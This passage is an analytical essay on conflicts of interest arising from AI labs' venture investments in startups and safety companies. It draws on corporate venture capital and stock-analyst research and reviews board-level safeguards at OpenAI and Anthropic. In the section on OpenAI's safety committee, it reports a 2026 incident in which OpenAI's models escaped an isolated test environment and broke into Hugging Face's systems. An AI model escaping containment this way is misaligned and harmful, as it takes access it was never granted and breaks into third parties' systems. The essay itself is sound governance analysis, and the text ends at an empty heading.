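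The startup went public in 30.6 percent of the independent firms' investments, 35.1 percent of the corporate funds' investments, and 39.3 percent of corporate investments with a "strategic fit", meaning that the startup worked in one of the parent company's lines of business. After Gompers and Lerner adjusted for the startup's age, stage, industry and location, only the investments with a strategic fit kept an advantage. In a later article, Gompers again credited corporate funds' better results exclusively to strategic investments, but this is only partly independent confirmation because he co-wrote the first study.

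The results also held when Gompers and Lerner counted the parent's potential suppliers and customers as a fit. A startup that buys access to a lab's models is a customer, so the finding may apply to the labs. If it does, a lab's most valuable stakes could be in the startups that depend most on its models and would lose most if the lab withdrew a model.

The study can't fully explain the advantage. Companies may pick better startups in a field they know, or they may help the startups after investing. If a lab's startups succeed because it picked well, the lab can leave them alone, but if they succeed because they get new models early, it has to keep providing early access for its stakes to stay valuable.

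Corporate funds also paid more, at valuations 18 to 30 percent higher after similar adjustments. The premium was no larger for startups with a strategic fit, even though a company should expect the greatest strategic benefits from them and so be willing to pay more. Gompers and Lerner suggest that companies are harder to overcharge in a field they understand, which would hold the price down. The study therefore does not show how much a startup is worth to its corporate investor beyond the value of the shares.

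### Corporate funds often close early

On average, a corporate investor in the sample made 4.4 investments over 2.5 years, while an independent firm made 43.5 over 7.1 years. Because some corporate programs were new, Gompers and Lerner also calculated the percentage of time each investor had been active since its first investment. The average was 35 percent for corporate programs and 72 percent for independent firms. Corporate programs that made at least half their investments in areas close to the parent company's business averaged 56 percent. After an adjustment for starting date, these programs lasted about as long as independent firms.

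Companies sometimes close corporate venture funds that earn good returns. Xerox started Xerox Technology Ventures in the late 1980s and earned about 56 percent a year from it, compared with an average of 13.7 percent for independent funds that began in 1989. Xerox still closed the fund in 1996, before the end of its planned ten years. The unit that replaced it gave managers less independence and paid them in a more ordinary way.

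This is mildly reassuring about the labs, because a parent company that will give up an excellent fund is unlikely to base its major decisions on a small portfolio. But it is a single case, and it did not involve safety.

In *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital*, Ma finds that companies tend to start venture arms after their own innovation has deteriorated and close them once it recovers. On this account, a venture arm is a temporary way to bring in outside ideas, so a short-lived fund has not necessarily failed.

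The AI labs don't fit that pattern well. OpenAI started its first fund when its own models were among the best in the world. By late 2025 the fund had made 44 investments, about as many as the average independent firm in Gompers and Lerner's sample. A lab that invests to create customers for its models has no obvious point to stop investing, so any conflict of interest could last as long as the lab sells models.

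A corporate venture unit is unlikely to survive if its objectives don't match its parent's expectations, according to *Resolving Muddled Objectives in Corporate Venture Capital*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article on a study of 59 of the most active units between 2017 and 2024. Gompers and Lerner describe an older version of the problem. Some companies hired outside venture capitalists and paid them according to financial results, then grew frustrated when they ignored the technologies the company cared about. OpenAI could have the same problem if it hires an established investor for its second fund.

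### Managers take more risk when they share in the profits

An established investor would probably expect carried interest. Dushnitsky and Shapira (2010), in *Entrepreneurial Finance Meets Organizational Reality*, studied how such pay affects corporate funds, using data on 13,096 funding rounds for US technology startups in the 1990s, 1,197 of which included a corporate investor. They learned how some of the corporate funds paid their managers from two surveys and a search of press reports. About a third of the funds that answered offered carried interest.

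The first three rows of the table compare individual funding rounds. The last row compares whole portfolios, using 300 corporate and 2,530 independent investors.

| | Independent firms only | Corporate fund with little or no performance pay | Corporate fund with strong performance pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the startup was at the earliest ("seed") stage | 18% | 11% | 14% |
| Chance that the startup was at a late stage | 12% | 20% | 16% |
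| Number of investors sharing the round | Baseline | 61% larger | 37% larger |
| Share of startups that went public or were sold | Baseline | 9.7 points higher | 20 points higher |

Managers on a fixed salary gain little from a big success and may be blamed for a failure. They chose older startups and shared the risk with more investors. Managers with performance pay behaved more like independent venture capitalists, and a larger share of their startups went public or were acquired.

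Dushnitsky and Shapira acknowledge that their findings could also arise because performance pay attracts people who are already bolder or better at picking startups. They tried to allow for differences between the corporate funds, but could compare the results of only 45 funds in this way. A startup's sale is also an imperfect measure of success, since the investors may have paid too much for their shares.

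The study supports the general claim that pay changes what fund managers do. However, risk in this study means the risk of losing money on a startup, and the managers made their own investment decisions, whereas the manager of a lab's fund doesn't decide when to release a model. The study also has no data on whether managers ask their parent company for favors. The change it found may even reduce the pressure on a lab, since a manager who backs younger startups has less to gain from getting a model a few weeks early.

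Many companies avoid giving their venture managers carried interest because other employees would resent it. Dushnitsky and Shapira cite a press report that the head of SAP's venture unit in Silicon Valley made a 6,000 percent return on its first $25 million fund and still drew an ordinary salary. Intel's management rejected a plan for carried interest around 2000, and the head of its venture group left for a private firm. OpenAI may have to choose between giving its fund manager a personal stake in the startups and risking a similar departure.

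### Startups fear that corporate investors will copy them

A corporate investor can also have a conflict of interest when dealing with a startup, because it may be able to copy the startup's invention. *Limitations to interorganizational knowledge acquisition* (2009), by Dushnitsky and Shaver, covers 1,646 young startups that raised money in the 1990s. A startup was less likely to get money from a company in its own industry where the law protected inventions weakly, and more likely to where protection was strong. Dushnitsky and Shaver argue that this is because a company won't invest until it has seen the invention, and founders won't show it to a company that could imitate it.

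Colombo and Shafi (2016), in *Swimming with sharks in Europe*, repeated the study with European startups. They also looked at two other defenses: waiting until a later funding round to take corporate money, and having a prominent independent venture firm as a backer. Both worked less well in Europe than in the United States, although legal protection was more effective for startups with such a backer.

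In *Swimming with Sharks*, Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt followed 701 startups in five technology industries from 1979 to 2003. Need for money had the largest effect they measured. When it rose by one standard deviation (roughly the typical gap between a startup and the average), the probability of taking corporate money rose by 10 percent. The probability rose by 4 percent when the funding round came one standard deviation later, and by 2 percent when trade secrets protected the industry's inventions one standard deviation better. The strength of patents made no significant difference. The patent result need not contradict Dushnitsky and Shaver, who looked specifically at investors from the startup's own industry.

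Katila and her colleagues also interviewed corporate investors, who often preferred not to take a seat on a startup's board because a director's legal duties to the startup could clash with the investor's own plans. An investor that stays off the board avoids those duties but still has the same interest in the startup's technology. A former head of the venture arm of Sun, a computer maker, told the researchers that the interests of a corporation and a startup are "seldom, if ever, aligned".

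A startup that builds on a lab's model has an additional reason to worry, because the lab is its supplier and may also sell a competing product, as OpenAI does with Codex. But AI startups may need a lot of money, and Katila and her colleagues found that this need was the strongest reason for taking the risk.

Founders who fear imitation may be slow to tell the lab how customers use their product, even when a model has started to behave dangerously. This is an inference, because all three studies are about whether startups accept corporate money, not what they later tell the investor.

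### Stock analysts favored their banks' clients

An investment bank underwrites a company when it organizes the sale of the company's shares to the public for a fee. The same bank may employ analysts who advise investors on whether to buy those shares. The fees give the bank a reason to want favorable advice, while investors want an honest opinion.

Michaely and Womack, in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, studied 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. Of the 214 recommendations to buy the shares within the first year, 112 came from the bank that had led the company's share sale and 102 from other firms. The lead bank had examined the company closely before the sale, so one might expect its analysts to know more and give better advice.

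Lead banks' analysts gave worse advice than other analysts. In the year after a recommendation, the shares they recommended did 5.3 percentage points worse than those of similar-sized companies, while shares that other analysts recommended did 13.1 points better. In the 30 days before the lead banks' analysts recommended them, shares had typically fallen by 1.6 percent relative to similar companies, while shares that other analysts recommended had risen by 4.1 percent. This timing is what we would expect if the banks were trying to prop up their clients' share prices.

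To test whether banks with a lot of underwriting business had weaker analysts, Michaely and Womack compared each bank's recommendations for its own clients with its recommendations for other companies. At 12 of the 14 banks, the other companies' shares did better. The problem therefore seems to come from the relationship with the client rather than the analysts' general ability.

The analysts had strong personal reasons to please the banks. Those who helped win underwriting business could earn bonuses two to four times as large as the bonuses of those who didn't. Michaely and Womack quote, from The Wall Street Journal, an internal Morgan Stanley memo whose stated aim was a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients". Some analysts may also have been sincere. They had often helped to prepare the sale, which Michaely and Womack suggest made them more inclined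 to justify the original price.

Investors could find out which bank had led a sale, and they seem to have partly allowed for the conflict. Share prices rose 2.7 percent around a recommendation from the lead bank and 4.4 percent around one from another firm, though chance could explain a difference of that size. The later losses suggest that investors should have been more skeptical. This is some evidence that people can know about a conflict and still not correct for it enough.

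Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts’ Conflicts Matter*, point out that banks also want to please companies that might become clients. Some of the "other" analysts in Michaely and Womack's comparison may therefore have had a conflict too, so the comparison could understate the bias. A conflict can also exist before any money changes hands, as it could at a lab that hopes to win a startup as a customer.

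Spindler (2006) argues in *Conflict or Credibility* that conflicted research benefited the markets. A bank's favorable report could signal good inside information that the law made it costly for a company to communicate directly, and the promise of coverage committed the bank to working harder for its client. The argument is theoretical and concerns benefits to companies and investors. Even if Spindler is right, a similar arrangement at a lab might benefit the lab and the startups it funds while leaving the public with more risk.

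Like the people who decide whether a model is safe, the analysts had to make a judgment from incomplete evidence, and their employer stood to gain from one answer. An analyst could lean toward a "buy" rating without stating anything false, just as a safety reviewer could lean toward treating a model as below a danger threshold.

The incentives at the banks were much more direct, however. An analyst's verdict on a company could help or hurt the bank's business with that company, and the analyst's bonus depended partly on such business. There is no evidence that labs pay their safety reviewers according to how portfolio companies perform. We therefore can't use the size of the analysts' bias to estimate how far a venture stake would sway a reviewer. If anything, underwriting fees are more like a lab's revenue from selling its models than like its returns on a venture stake, because both fees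 and model sales come from the company's main business.

### Owning shares did not make analysts more favorable

Investment banks and other brokerage firms also bought shares in startups that later went public, and their analysts then rated those companies. Of the conflicts covered in studies of analysts, this one is the most similar to that of a lab with stakes in startups. *Equity ownership in IPO issuers by brokerage firms and affiliated research coverage* (Li and Masulis, 2007), a working paper, covers 1,235 venture-backed companies that went public between 1994 and 2000 and 8,551 analyst recommendations from their first year as public companies. Brokerage firms that held a stake owned an average of 4.45 percent of the company.

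Li and Masulis found that the larger a firm's stake in a company, the less likely its analysts were to be overly optimistic compared with analysts at firms without a stake, and the more likely they were to give a negative recommendation. Critics had expected these analysts to be especially biased. Investors also reacted more strongly to their advice. If investors had trusted it too much, the recommended shares would have done worse over the following year, but they did not.

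Early investors usually have to wait about six months after a company goes public before they can sell. A firm with a stake would want the price to be high when that period ends, so the temptation to favor the company should be greatest then. Li and Masulis also found that the firm's analysts did not issue more favorable recommendations around that time than other analysts did.

An average across thousands of recommendations can hide individual cases that look bad. For example, the venture arm of the investment bank Chase H&Q sold its shares in the internet company Infospace at a 7,000 percent profit as soon as it was allowed to, while the bank's analyst was calling the shares a "must-own holding".

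Li and Masulis suggest that the firms with stakes were more careful because they often had better information about the companies, risked investor lawsuits over misleading advice, and expected to sell shares in other companies to the same investors later. The stakes also led firms to give the companies more attention. A one-standard-deviation increase in the stake made a firm about 8 percent more likely to assign one of its top-ranked analysts.

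The study has limits. The firms chose which startups to invest in, and those startups were larger than the others, so the two groups may have differed in ways that Li and Masulis could not fully adjust for. More than 85 percent of all recommendations at the time were "buy" or "strong buy". Underwriters had to disclose their stakes when a company went public, and other firms had to disclose stakes above 5 percent, so the results can't show what analysts would have done if the stakes had been secret.

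Still, these stakes mattered much more to the firms than startup stakes do to the labs. According to Li and Masulis, profits from taking such companies public made up about 15 percent of Goldman Sachs's net income in 1999, while OpenAI's second fund is about 0.03 percent of OpenAI's valuation. If holdings on that scale did not make analysts more favorable, a lab's far smaller holdings are less worrying.

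Personal stakes are harder to study. Li and Masulis cite an SEC survey in which nearly 30 percent of the analysts questioned had bought cheap shares in private companies that they later covered. Some made millions of dollars by trading against their own advice. But Li and Masulis also cite a small study by Johnston (2006), which found that analysts who owned shares were, if anything, less biased in their recommendations. In 2002 regulators banned analysts from buying shares in such companies before they went public and from trading against their own recommendations, so later researchers have had little chance to settle whether owning shares biases analysts.

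Labs also lack some of the checks that may have kept analysts honest. An analyst who recommended a bad company could expect its share price to fall within a year or two, and clients who had lost money would notice. A lab that releases a model too early may see no harm for years, or ever. The people harmed may never have dealt with the lab and may be unable to trace the harm to its decision. Outsiders also can't check a lab's safety judgments against later outcomes the way Michaely and Womack checked 214 analyst recommendations against later share prices.

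## What changes when a lab owns part of a safety company?

AI labs also invest in startups that try to make AI less dangerous. The greater worry with these startups is that they will go easy on the lab, not that the lab will neglect safety to protect them, as it might with an ordinary portfolio company. A stake of a few million dollars means almost nothing to OpenAI or Anthropic, but the startup may rely on the lab for cash and early access to models.

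### Goodfire, Adaptive, Valthos and Red Queen Bio

Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. Its platform, Ember, lets customers examine a model's inner workings and adjust its behavior, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’*. Anthropic joined a $50 million round led by Menlo Ventures less than a year after Goodfire's founding, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. A lead investor normally puts in the most, so Anthropic probably supplied less than half the money.

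Goodfire then raised another $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* lists nine investors in that round "and others", and Anthropic is not among the nine.

Adaptive Security trains employees to recognize AI impersonation by staging fake calls, emails and texts. OpenAI's first venture fund and Andreessen Horowitz led the company's $43 million funding round in April 2025. It was OpenAI's first investment in a cybersecurity company, according to Adaptive Security's *We’ve Raised $43M from a16z & the OpenAI Startup Fund*. The fund led a further $12 million investment that September, according to Security On Screen's *Adaptive Security raises $81m Series B to stop AI-powered cyber threats*. In December it joined an $81 million round led by Bain Capital Ventures, which brought Adaptive's total funding to $146.5 million, according to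 Cooley's *Adaptive Security Raises $81 Million Series B* (2025).

Valthos and Red Queen Bio both work on defenses against biological attacks. Valthos builds AI systems that analyze biological sequences and help update medicines quickly. Its investors include OpenAI's first fund, Lux Capital and Founders Fund, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI-Backed Valthos Raises $30 Million to Combat AI-Enabled Biological Threats*. It had nine employees when it announced its plans in October 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Backs a New Venture Trying to Thwart AI Bio-Attacks*.

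Red Queen Bio looks for biological dangers that AI could create and develops defenses against them. Seetharaman (2025), in *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons*, reports that OpenAI led the company's first funding round, worth $15 million, in November 2025. The other investors were Cerberus Ventures, Fifty Years and Halcyon Futures.

OpenAI's first fund invests outside money, so OpenAI may not own any shares in Adaptive or Valthos. OpenAI itself seems to have invested in Red Queen Bio, because members of its board approved that investment.

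Labs have continued to put money into security companies in 2026. In March, the Anthology Fund, Menlo's partnership with Anthropic, joined a $40 million round for RunSybil, whose AI agents hack a company's software to find its weaknesses. Khosla Ventures led the round, according to Goldman's *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI’s first security hire* (2026). The same month, OpenAI agreed to buy an AI security company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Partner Tenex Raises $250 Million for AI Security Tools* (2026).

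### Paying for defenses that are hard to sell

Suppose a startup develops a treatment for a virus that nobody has built yet. The startup has no patients to charge, and if the treatment deters an attack, people who paid nothing benefit as much as those who paid. Private investors tend to spend less on such work than it is worth to the public. A lab whose models add to the danger has a reason, and arguably a duty, to fund some of the missing work.

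OpenAI's published reasons are similar. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told Seetharaman that the company wanted to make society's defenses more resilient and that more technology is one of the best ways to reduce risk. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) sets out a plan to build strong defenses with trusted partners before less responsible people can use similar abilities to do harm. Menlo Ventures says only that Anthropic's investment in Goodfire was "a show of conviction".

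The argument fits some of these companies better than others. Adaptive signed up more than a hundred customers within months of its launch, and well-known venture firms have backed it, so it would probably have found money without OpenAI. Goodfire could probably also have raised money without a lab by the time of its $150 million round. OpenAI's money is most likely to have made a difference at Red Queen Bio, which was raising a small first round to prepare for attacks that may never happen.

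Startups like this also need to know what new models can do. Goodwin (2025), the law firm that advised Red Queen Bio on the deal, says the company works with AI labs to identify risks. If Red Queen Bio learned only on release day that a model could help someone design a toxin, it would have no time to prepare a defense.

But a lab can give a startup access without buying shares. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a program in which OpenAI pays for selected developers to use GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model. One of them, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, screens DNA orders so that suppliers can refuse dangerous ones. OpenAI doesn't mention owning a stake in the company. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the British government put £100 million into a new biosecurity lab, and OpenAI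 and Anthropic offered up to £200 million in credits and model access.

A grant can pay for salaries and laboratory equipment, which credits can't, and it gives the AI lab no ownership. The main advantage of buying shares instead is that the lab may get its money back and can then fund more startups. That matters little here, because Red Queen Bio's whole funding round was tiny compared with OpenAI's revenue.

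### Wary rivals and methods that sell

A safety company can do more good if every lab uses it. But it may need confidential details to examine an unreleased model, and Google might not want to give those to a company partly owned by OpenAI. OpenAI's decision to cut off Cursor suggests that labs care who owns the companies they deal with. Goodwin refers to "frontier labs", which suggests that Red Queen Bio has partners besides OpenAI, but doesn't name them.

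Investors also favor safety methods that a company can sell. Goodfire's platform can help researchers understand a model and help customers improve the model's performance. An investor who wanted a quick return might press Goodfire to concentrate on performance. A startup also can't sell a lab's decision to delay a model, even if the delay makes people much safer. This preference for methods that sell would be a serious problem if labs bought stakes instead of spending on other safety work, but there is no evidence that they do.

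A stake in a defense company could gain value in a disaster, because demand for defenses would rise. If a lab owned 20 percent of a $500 million biosecurity company and the company's value tripled after an attack, the lab would gain $200 million. In the earlier example of a release decision, that gain would raise the highest risk the lab would tolerate from 2.00 percent to 2.01 percent, which is far too little to make the lab reckless.

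### Suppliers and evaluators

A company that sells safety tools has fewer chances to favor its shareholder than a company that judges whether models are safe. If Adaptive's training fails, its customers will notice their employees still falling for fake calls and can stop paying. Adaptive also has no known part in OpenAI's decisions to release models. An evaluator tests what a model can do, and its results may influence whether the lab releases the model. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the evaluator had chosen lenient tests.

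An insurer would also judge a lab's models when it set the price of covering them. If a lab owned 20 percent of its insurer and was undercharged by $10 million, it would save $10 million and lose $2 million through its shares, while the other owners would lose $8 million. The low price would also make the lab's models look safer than they are. None of the startups above is known to sell such insurance.

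Interpretability tools can be used to develop models or to provide evidence that they are safe. Goodfire's Ember is an ordinary product when a customer uses it to improve a model. If Anthropic cited Ember's output as evidence that a new Claude model was safe to release, Goodfire's independence would start to matter.

An evaluator needs more independence for some tasks than for others. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, says in *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that outside assessments can confirm a lab's safety claims, add independent methods or supply expertise. A safety company partly owned by a lab can still supply it with expertise, but is badly placed to confirm the lab's safety claims.

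### Red Queen Bio's work on GPT-5

At least one developer of a leading AI model owns part of a company that helped evaluate that model. News of OpenAI's investment in Red Queen Bio came out in November 2025, and a month later OpenAI published an evaluation of GPT-5 that it had built with the company. There may be other cases, since private companies don't usually publish full lists of their shareholders.

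OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard procedure for copying DNA in bacteria. Scientists carried out the changes and gave the model the results, and it proposed more. The best combination produced 79 times as many correct copies as the original procedure. OpenAI says the model's behavior in this work informs the company's biosecurity risk assessments and the design of its safeguards.

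One evaluator might conclude from this result that GPT-5 can invent laboratory methods, and another that it mostly found a convenient shortcut. Most of the gain came from concentrating the bacteria before adding the DNA, which on its own improved the procedure 36-fold. A new way of joining the DNA, using two extra proteins, improved it 2.6-fold. When the scientists retested the eight most promising reactions for joining DNA, many did less well than at first, so how capable a model looks can also depend on how much retesting the evaluator does.

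OpenAI's ownership could bias such work in either direction. A weak result makes it easier to argue that a model is safe to release, but a strong one helps sell the model to scientists. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Miles Wang called the gain "really exciting". Red Queen Bio also benefits if people believe that AI is making biological threats worse. An outsider who suspects bias therefore can't assume that the real danger is greater than reported.

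This case should not be overstated. Red Queen Bio helped build a test, and nothing suggests that OpenAI asked the company whether GPT-5 was safe to release. OpenAI says other outside groups test its models before release. It had also worked on tests of biological risk with Red Queen Bio's parent company, the drug developer Helix Nano, before the investment, and may have bought the shares because it valued that work.

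Even so, OpenAI could have been more open. Its report on the experiment calls Red Queen Bio "a biosecurity start-up" and doesn't mention OpenAI's stake in the company. The investment was already public, but someone who read only the report would not have known about it.

Some of OpenAI's leaders also have a personal interest. Sam Altman and Nicole Seligman, a director, had invested in Helix Nano and were due to receive shares in Red Queen Bio. Kwon had an indirect stake worth less than $2,500. OpenAI told Seetharaman that these executives took no part in approving the investment, and that its chief compliance officer and directors without a conflict had reviewed it. That recusal covered the investment, but Altman and Seligman could still face a decision about a model's biological risks in which Red Queen Bio's findings matter.

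### Evaluators that turn down the labs' money

METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, relies on donations and restricts funding from the labs. Its head, Elizabeth Barnes, writes that it has not accepted payment from the leading labs for running evaluations. According to its donation page, it also can't accept donations that those labs' employees make or direct. METR commits to disclosing, in its reports on companies, any conflict of interest it could not remove.

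This policy makes hiring harder for METR, which Barnes says has to compete with the labs for staff. METR also still depends on labs for access to their models, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have let it use for free. A lab that disliked METR's findings could stop cooperating, though doing so might hurt the lab's reputation more than the findings would.

Accountants who audit a company may not hold shares in it, because they would lose money if their report drove the share price down. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations*, part of a US government report on holding AI developers to account, calls independence "foundational to auditing in other fields".

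The same rule for AI would stop evaluators from owning shares in the labs they test. Red Queen Bio's situation is the reverse, since OpenAI owns part of the evaluator. If Red Queen Bio published a damaging report on OpenAI, it might lose OpenAI's support in its next funding round, rather than lose money on shares it held. This also limits what we can learn from Li and Masulis, who found that analysts were not more favorable to companies in which their employers held shares.

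METR is not an auditor either. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

Evaluators can also depend on a lab that owns none of their shares. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small and may come to rely on regular contracts from one AI company. If a lab owns a tenth of an evaluator but provides only 5 percent of its revenue, that evaluator could survive angering the lab more easily than a firm with no lab shareholders could survive losing a lab that provided 80 percent of its revenue.

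## Which safeguards have the labs adopted?

Most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's public safeguards operate through their boards of directors. OpenAI's directors must ignore money when deciding safety questions. At Anthropic, trustees who should have no financial interest choose most of the directors. These rules can help when a decision reaches the board, such as whether to release a major model. But a startup that wants early access or an exemption is more likely to ask executives or staff.

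### OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policy

In December 2023 OpenAI's board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's firing. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that WilmerHale had found the directors fired Altman because they no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety. OpenAI also said it was strengthening its conflict-of-interest policy. That month, control of its first fund passed from Altman to Hathaway.

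The board's announcement gave few details about what the stronger policy required (Tong and Tiwary 2024), and OpenAI still hadn't disclosed the requirements by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain.

The known examples of recusal at OpenAI come from its investment in Red Queen Bio and from Altman's testimony, and all of them concern deals. They don't show whether an executive who owns part of a startup must also step aside when OpenAI decides whether to restrict a model the startup uses.

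Recusal also does little when OpenAI itself owns the stake. If the second fund holds shares in a startup, every OpenAI executive works for the owner, so recusing them all would leave nobody to make the decision. OpenAI could still exclude the people who run the fund, since they have the most direct interest in the startup.

The March 2024 changes included an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. Someone who saw a fund manager pressing the safety team to clear a model could use it to report the pressure. People are less likely to report a series of polite requests that each seem reasonable, because they would first have to recognize that something was wrong.

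### Directors must consider only the mission

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan and secured commitments in return for not objecting.

The most important safeguard for conflicts of interest is a provision in the charter of OpenAI's new company. On safety and security issues, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest", according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists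 the same commitment.

Neither document mentions venture funds or stakes in startups, but "any other interest" is broad enough to include them. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the value of a $400 million fund against a risk to the public, but OpenAI's directors have to disregard both the fund and the much larger revenue from selling the model. The provision may also protect directors from shareholders who complain that caution cost them money.

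One of this safeguard's three weaknesses is that OpenAI's mission is vague enough for directors to use it to justify commercial decisions. A director could say that a medical startup's product benefits humanity, or that OpenAI needs revenue to pursue its mission. Both arguments might be sincere, but they would still favor an earlier release.

Another problem is that the rule asks directors to ignore an interest rather than withdraw from the decision. A director who sincerely believes that money doesn't influence them may be wrong, as some of the stock analysts who favored their banks' clients may have been.

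The provision applies to directors, but executives make most decisions about models. Altman, who is both a director and chief executive, must consider only the mission when he acts on safety matters as a director. The memorandum doesn't extend this rule to his work as chief executive.

### Who the directors are

The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent, meaning they don't work for OpenAI and have no interest that could compromise their judgment. The board itself decides who meets that standard.

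Not For Private Gain found that six of the ten directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market in September 2026. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince lead financial companies that buy from OpenAI.

These ties can create the same pressures as a venture stake. If OpenAI withdrew a model that Sierra depended on, Taylor's company could lose customers, whether or not OpenAI owned any of its shares. A list of OpenAI's investments would not reveal this conflict.

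The nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors, but nearly the same people sit on both boards. The commitments required the nonprofit to have at least two directors who don't also serve on the company's board. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the nonprofit's safety committee, was the first. Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, says this met the minimum but left nine of the 11 directors on both boards.

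Under OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general, the state can take a dispute over the company's commitments to court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Senior people at OpenAI have to be available for regular meetings with the attorney general's office. The company must also publish annual reports on its progress toward its mission, though the memorandum doesn't specify that they cover its investments. But an attorney general would struggle to prove that a director had secretly taken a startup's interests into account.

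Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule, citing security incidents in 2026. Those incidents are evidence of poor safety practices, but they don't show that directors were protecting anyone's investment, since an organization with no financial interest could have made the same mistakes.

### A committee that can stop a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest power to overrule executives. It became an independent board committee in September 2024, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Company leaders brief it on safety tests before major releases.

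The 2025 commitments kept the committee in the nonprofit and promised it a contract with an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety. According to the California Attorney General's memorandum, the committee can halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". If executives judge that a model falls just below a danger threshold, the committee can therefore stop the release without having to prove them wrong.

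Kolter's testimony shows that the committee uses its power. He described two formal requests for delay and said that requests for more information had delayed models "many other times". A startup waiting for one of those models could have complained to executives, but they had no authority to release it over the committee's objection.

The committee has conflicts of its own, however. D'Angelo was one of its four members in 2024. Nicole Seligman, another member, was due to receive shares in Red Queen Bio. If the committee later had to judge a model's biological risks using the startup's work, the mission-only rule would require her to disregard her shares. OpenAI's policy is undisclosed, so it is unclear whether she would also have to recuse herself.

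The committee also depends on others to tell it about problems. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to helping them oversee the company. Kolter can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors, but this helps only with matters that reach that board.

Staff below the committee make many safety decisions, as a serious incident in 2026 illustrates. OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On June 27 OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the models crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee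 knew about the earlier warning signs. No portfolio company is known to have been involved, but the committee could find it just as hard to see a decision that did involve one.

OpenAI hasn't publicly explained which decisions count as "safety and security" matters. The committee's approval right presumably covers the release of a major new model, but it may not cover giving that model to five startups a month early.

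### Reviews before a model moves forward

Much of the work of judging a model's safety happens before the board committee sees it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the process into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The review covers the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is too weak, OpenAI may stop training or hold the model back.

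OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may check the decision at each stage, and a board committee oversees the process. The OpenAI Preparedness Framework lets the company's leaders reject the group's advice, so an executive who wanted to help a portfolio company could overrule the group, although the committee could still step in.

OpenAI also wants to use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about the risks of a model or training run. Engineers already use them in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain advanced training. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because AI models are harder to analyze than aircraft or reactors.

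Suppose a startup plans to launch a product in three weeks, and the model it needs has failed one test. An executive who wants to release the model anyway would have to explain in writing why the remaining risk is acceptable. Others could then examine the explanation and might notice that it relied on a weaker test than the one the model failed. Without a written argument, the executive could say that the evidence as a whole looked good enough.

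Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI documents why it considers a model's severe risks acceptable and when that reasoning might stop being valid. But the framework has no rule on conflicts of interest or investments, so it doesn't require the person writing the justification to mention that a portfolio company is waiting for the model or that the head of the venture fund called about it.

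California law makes the framework partly enforceable, since the state can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it fails to follow the framework it published. These fines don't cover subjects the framework leaves out. A $1 million fine would equal only about ten minutes of OpenAI's revenue at its September 2026 rate of sales.

Early access doesn't fit neatly into the three stages. 日本時事新聞 describes internal deployment as use by employees and external deployment as broad availability to people and organizations. A startup's use of a model before its public release fits neither description. OpenAI may apply the full external review before sharing a model with anyone outside the company, but this isn't clear from the summary.

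Some of OpenAI's security measures against theft and leaks could also work as information barriers. The Frontier Governance Framework limits the use of unreleased models to authorized staff, and in 2024 OpenAI said it was dividing up sensitive information more strictly inside the company. These measures might keep a fund manager from trying an unreleased model, but a manager who knew only its planned release date could still press for that date on a startup's behalf.

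### Outside assessors

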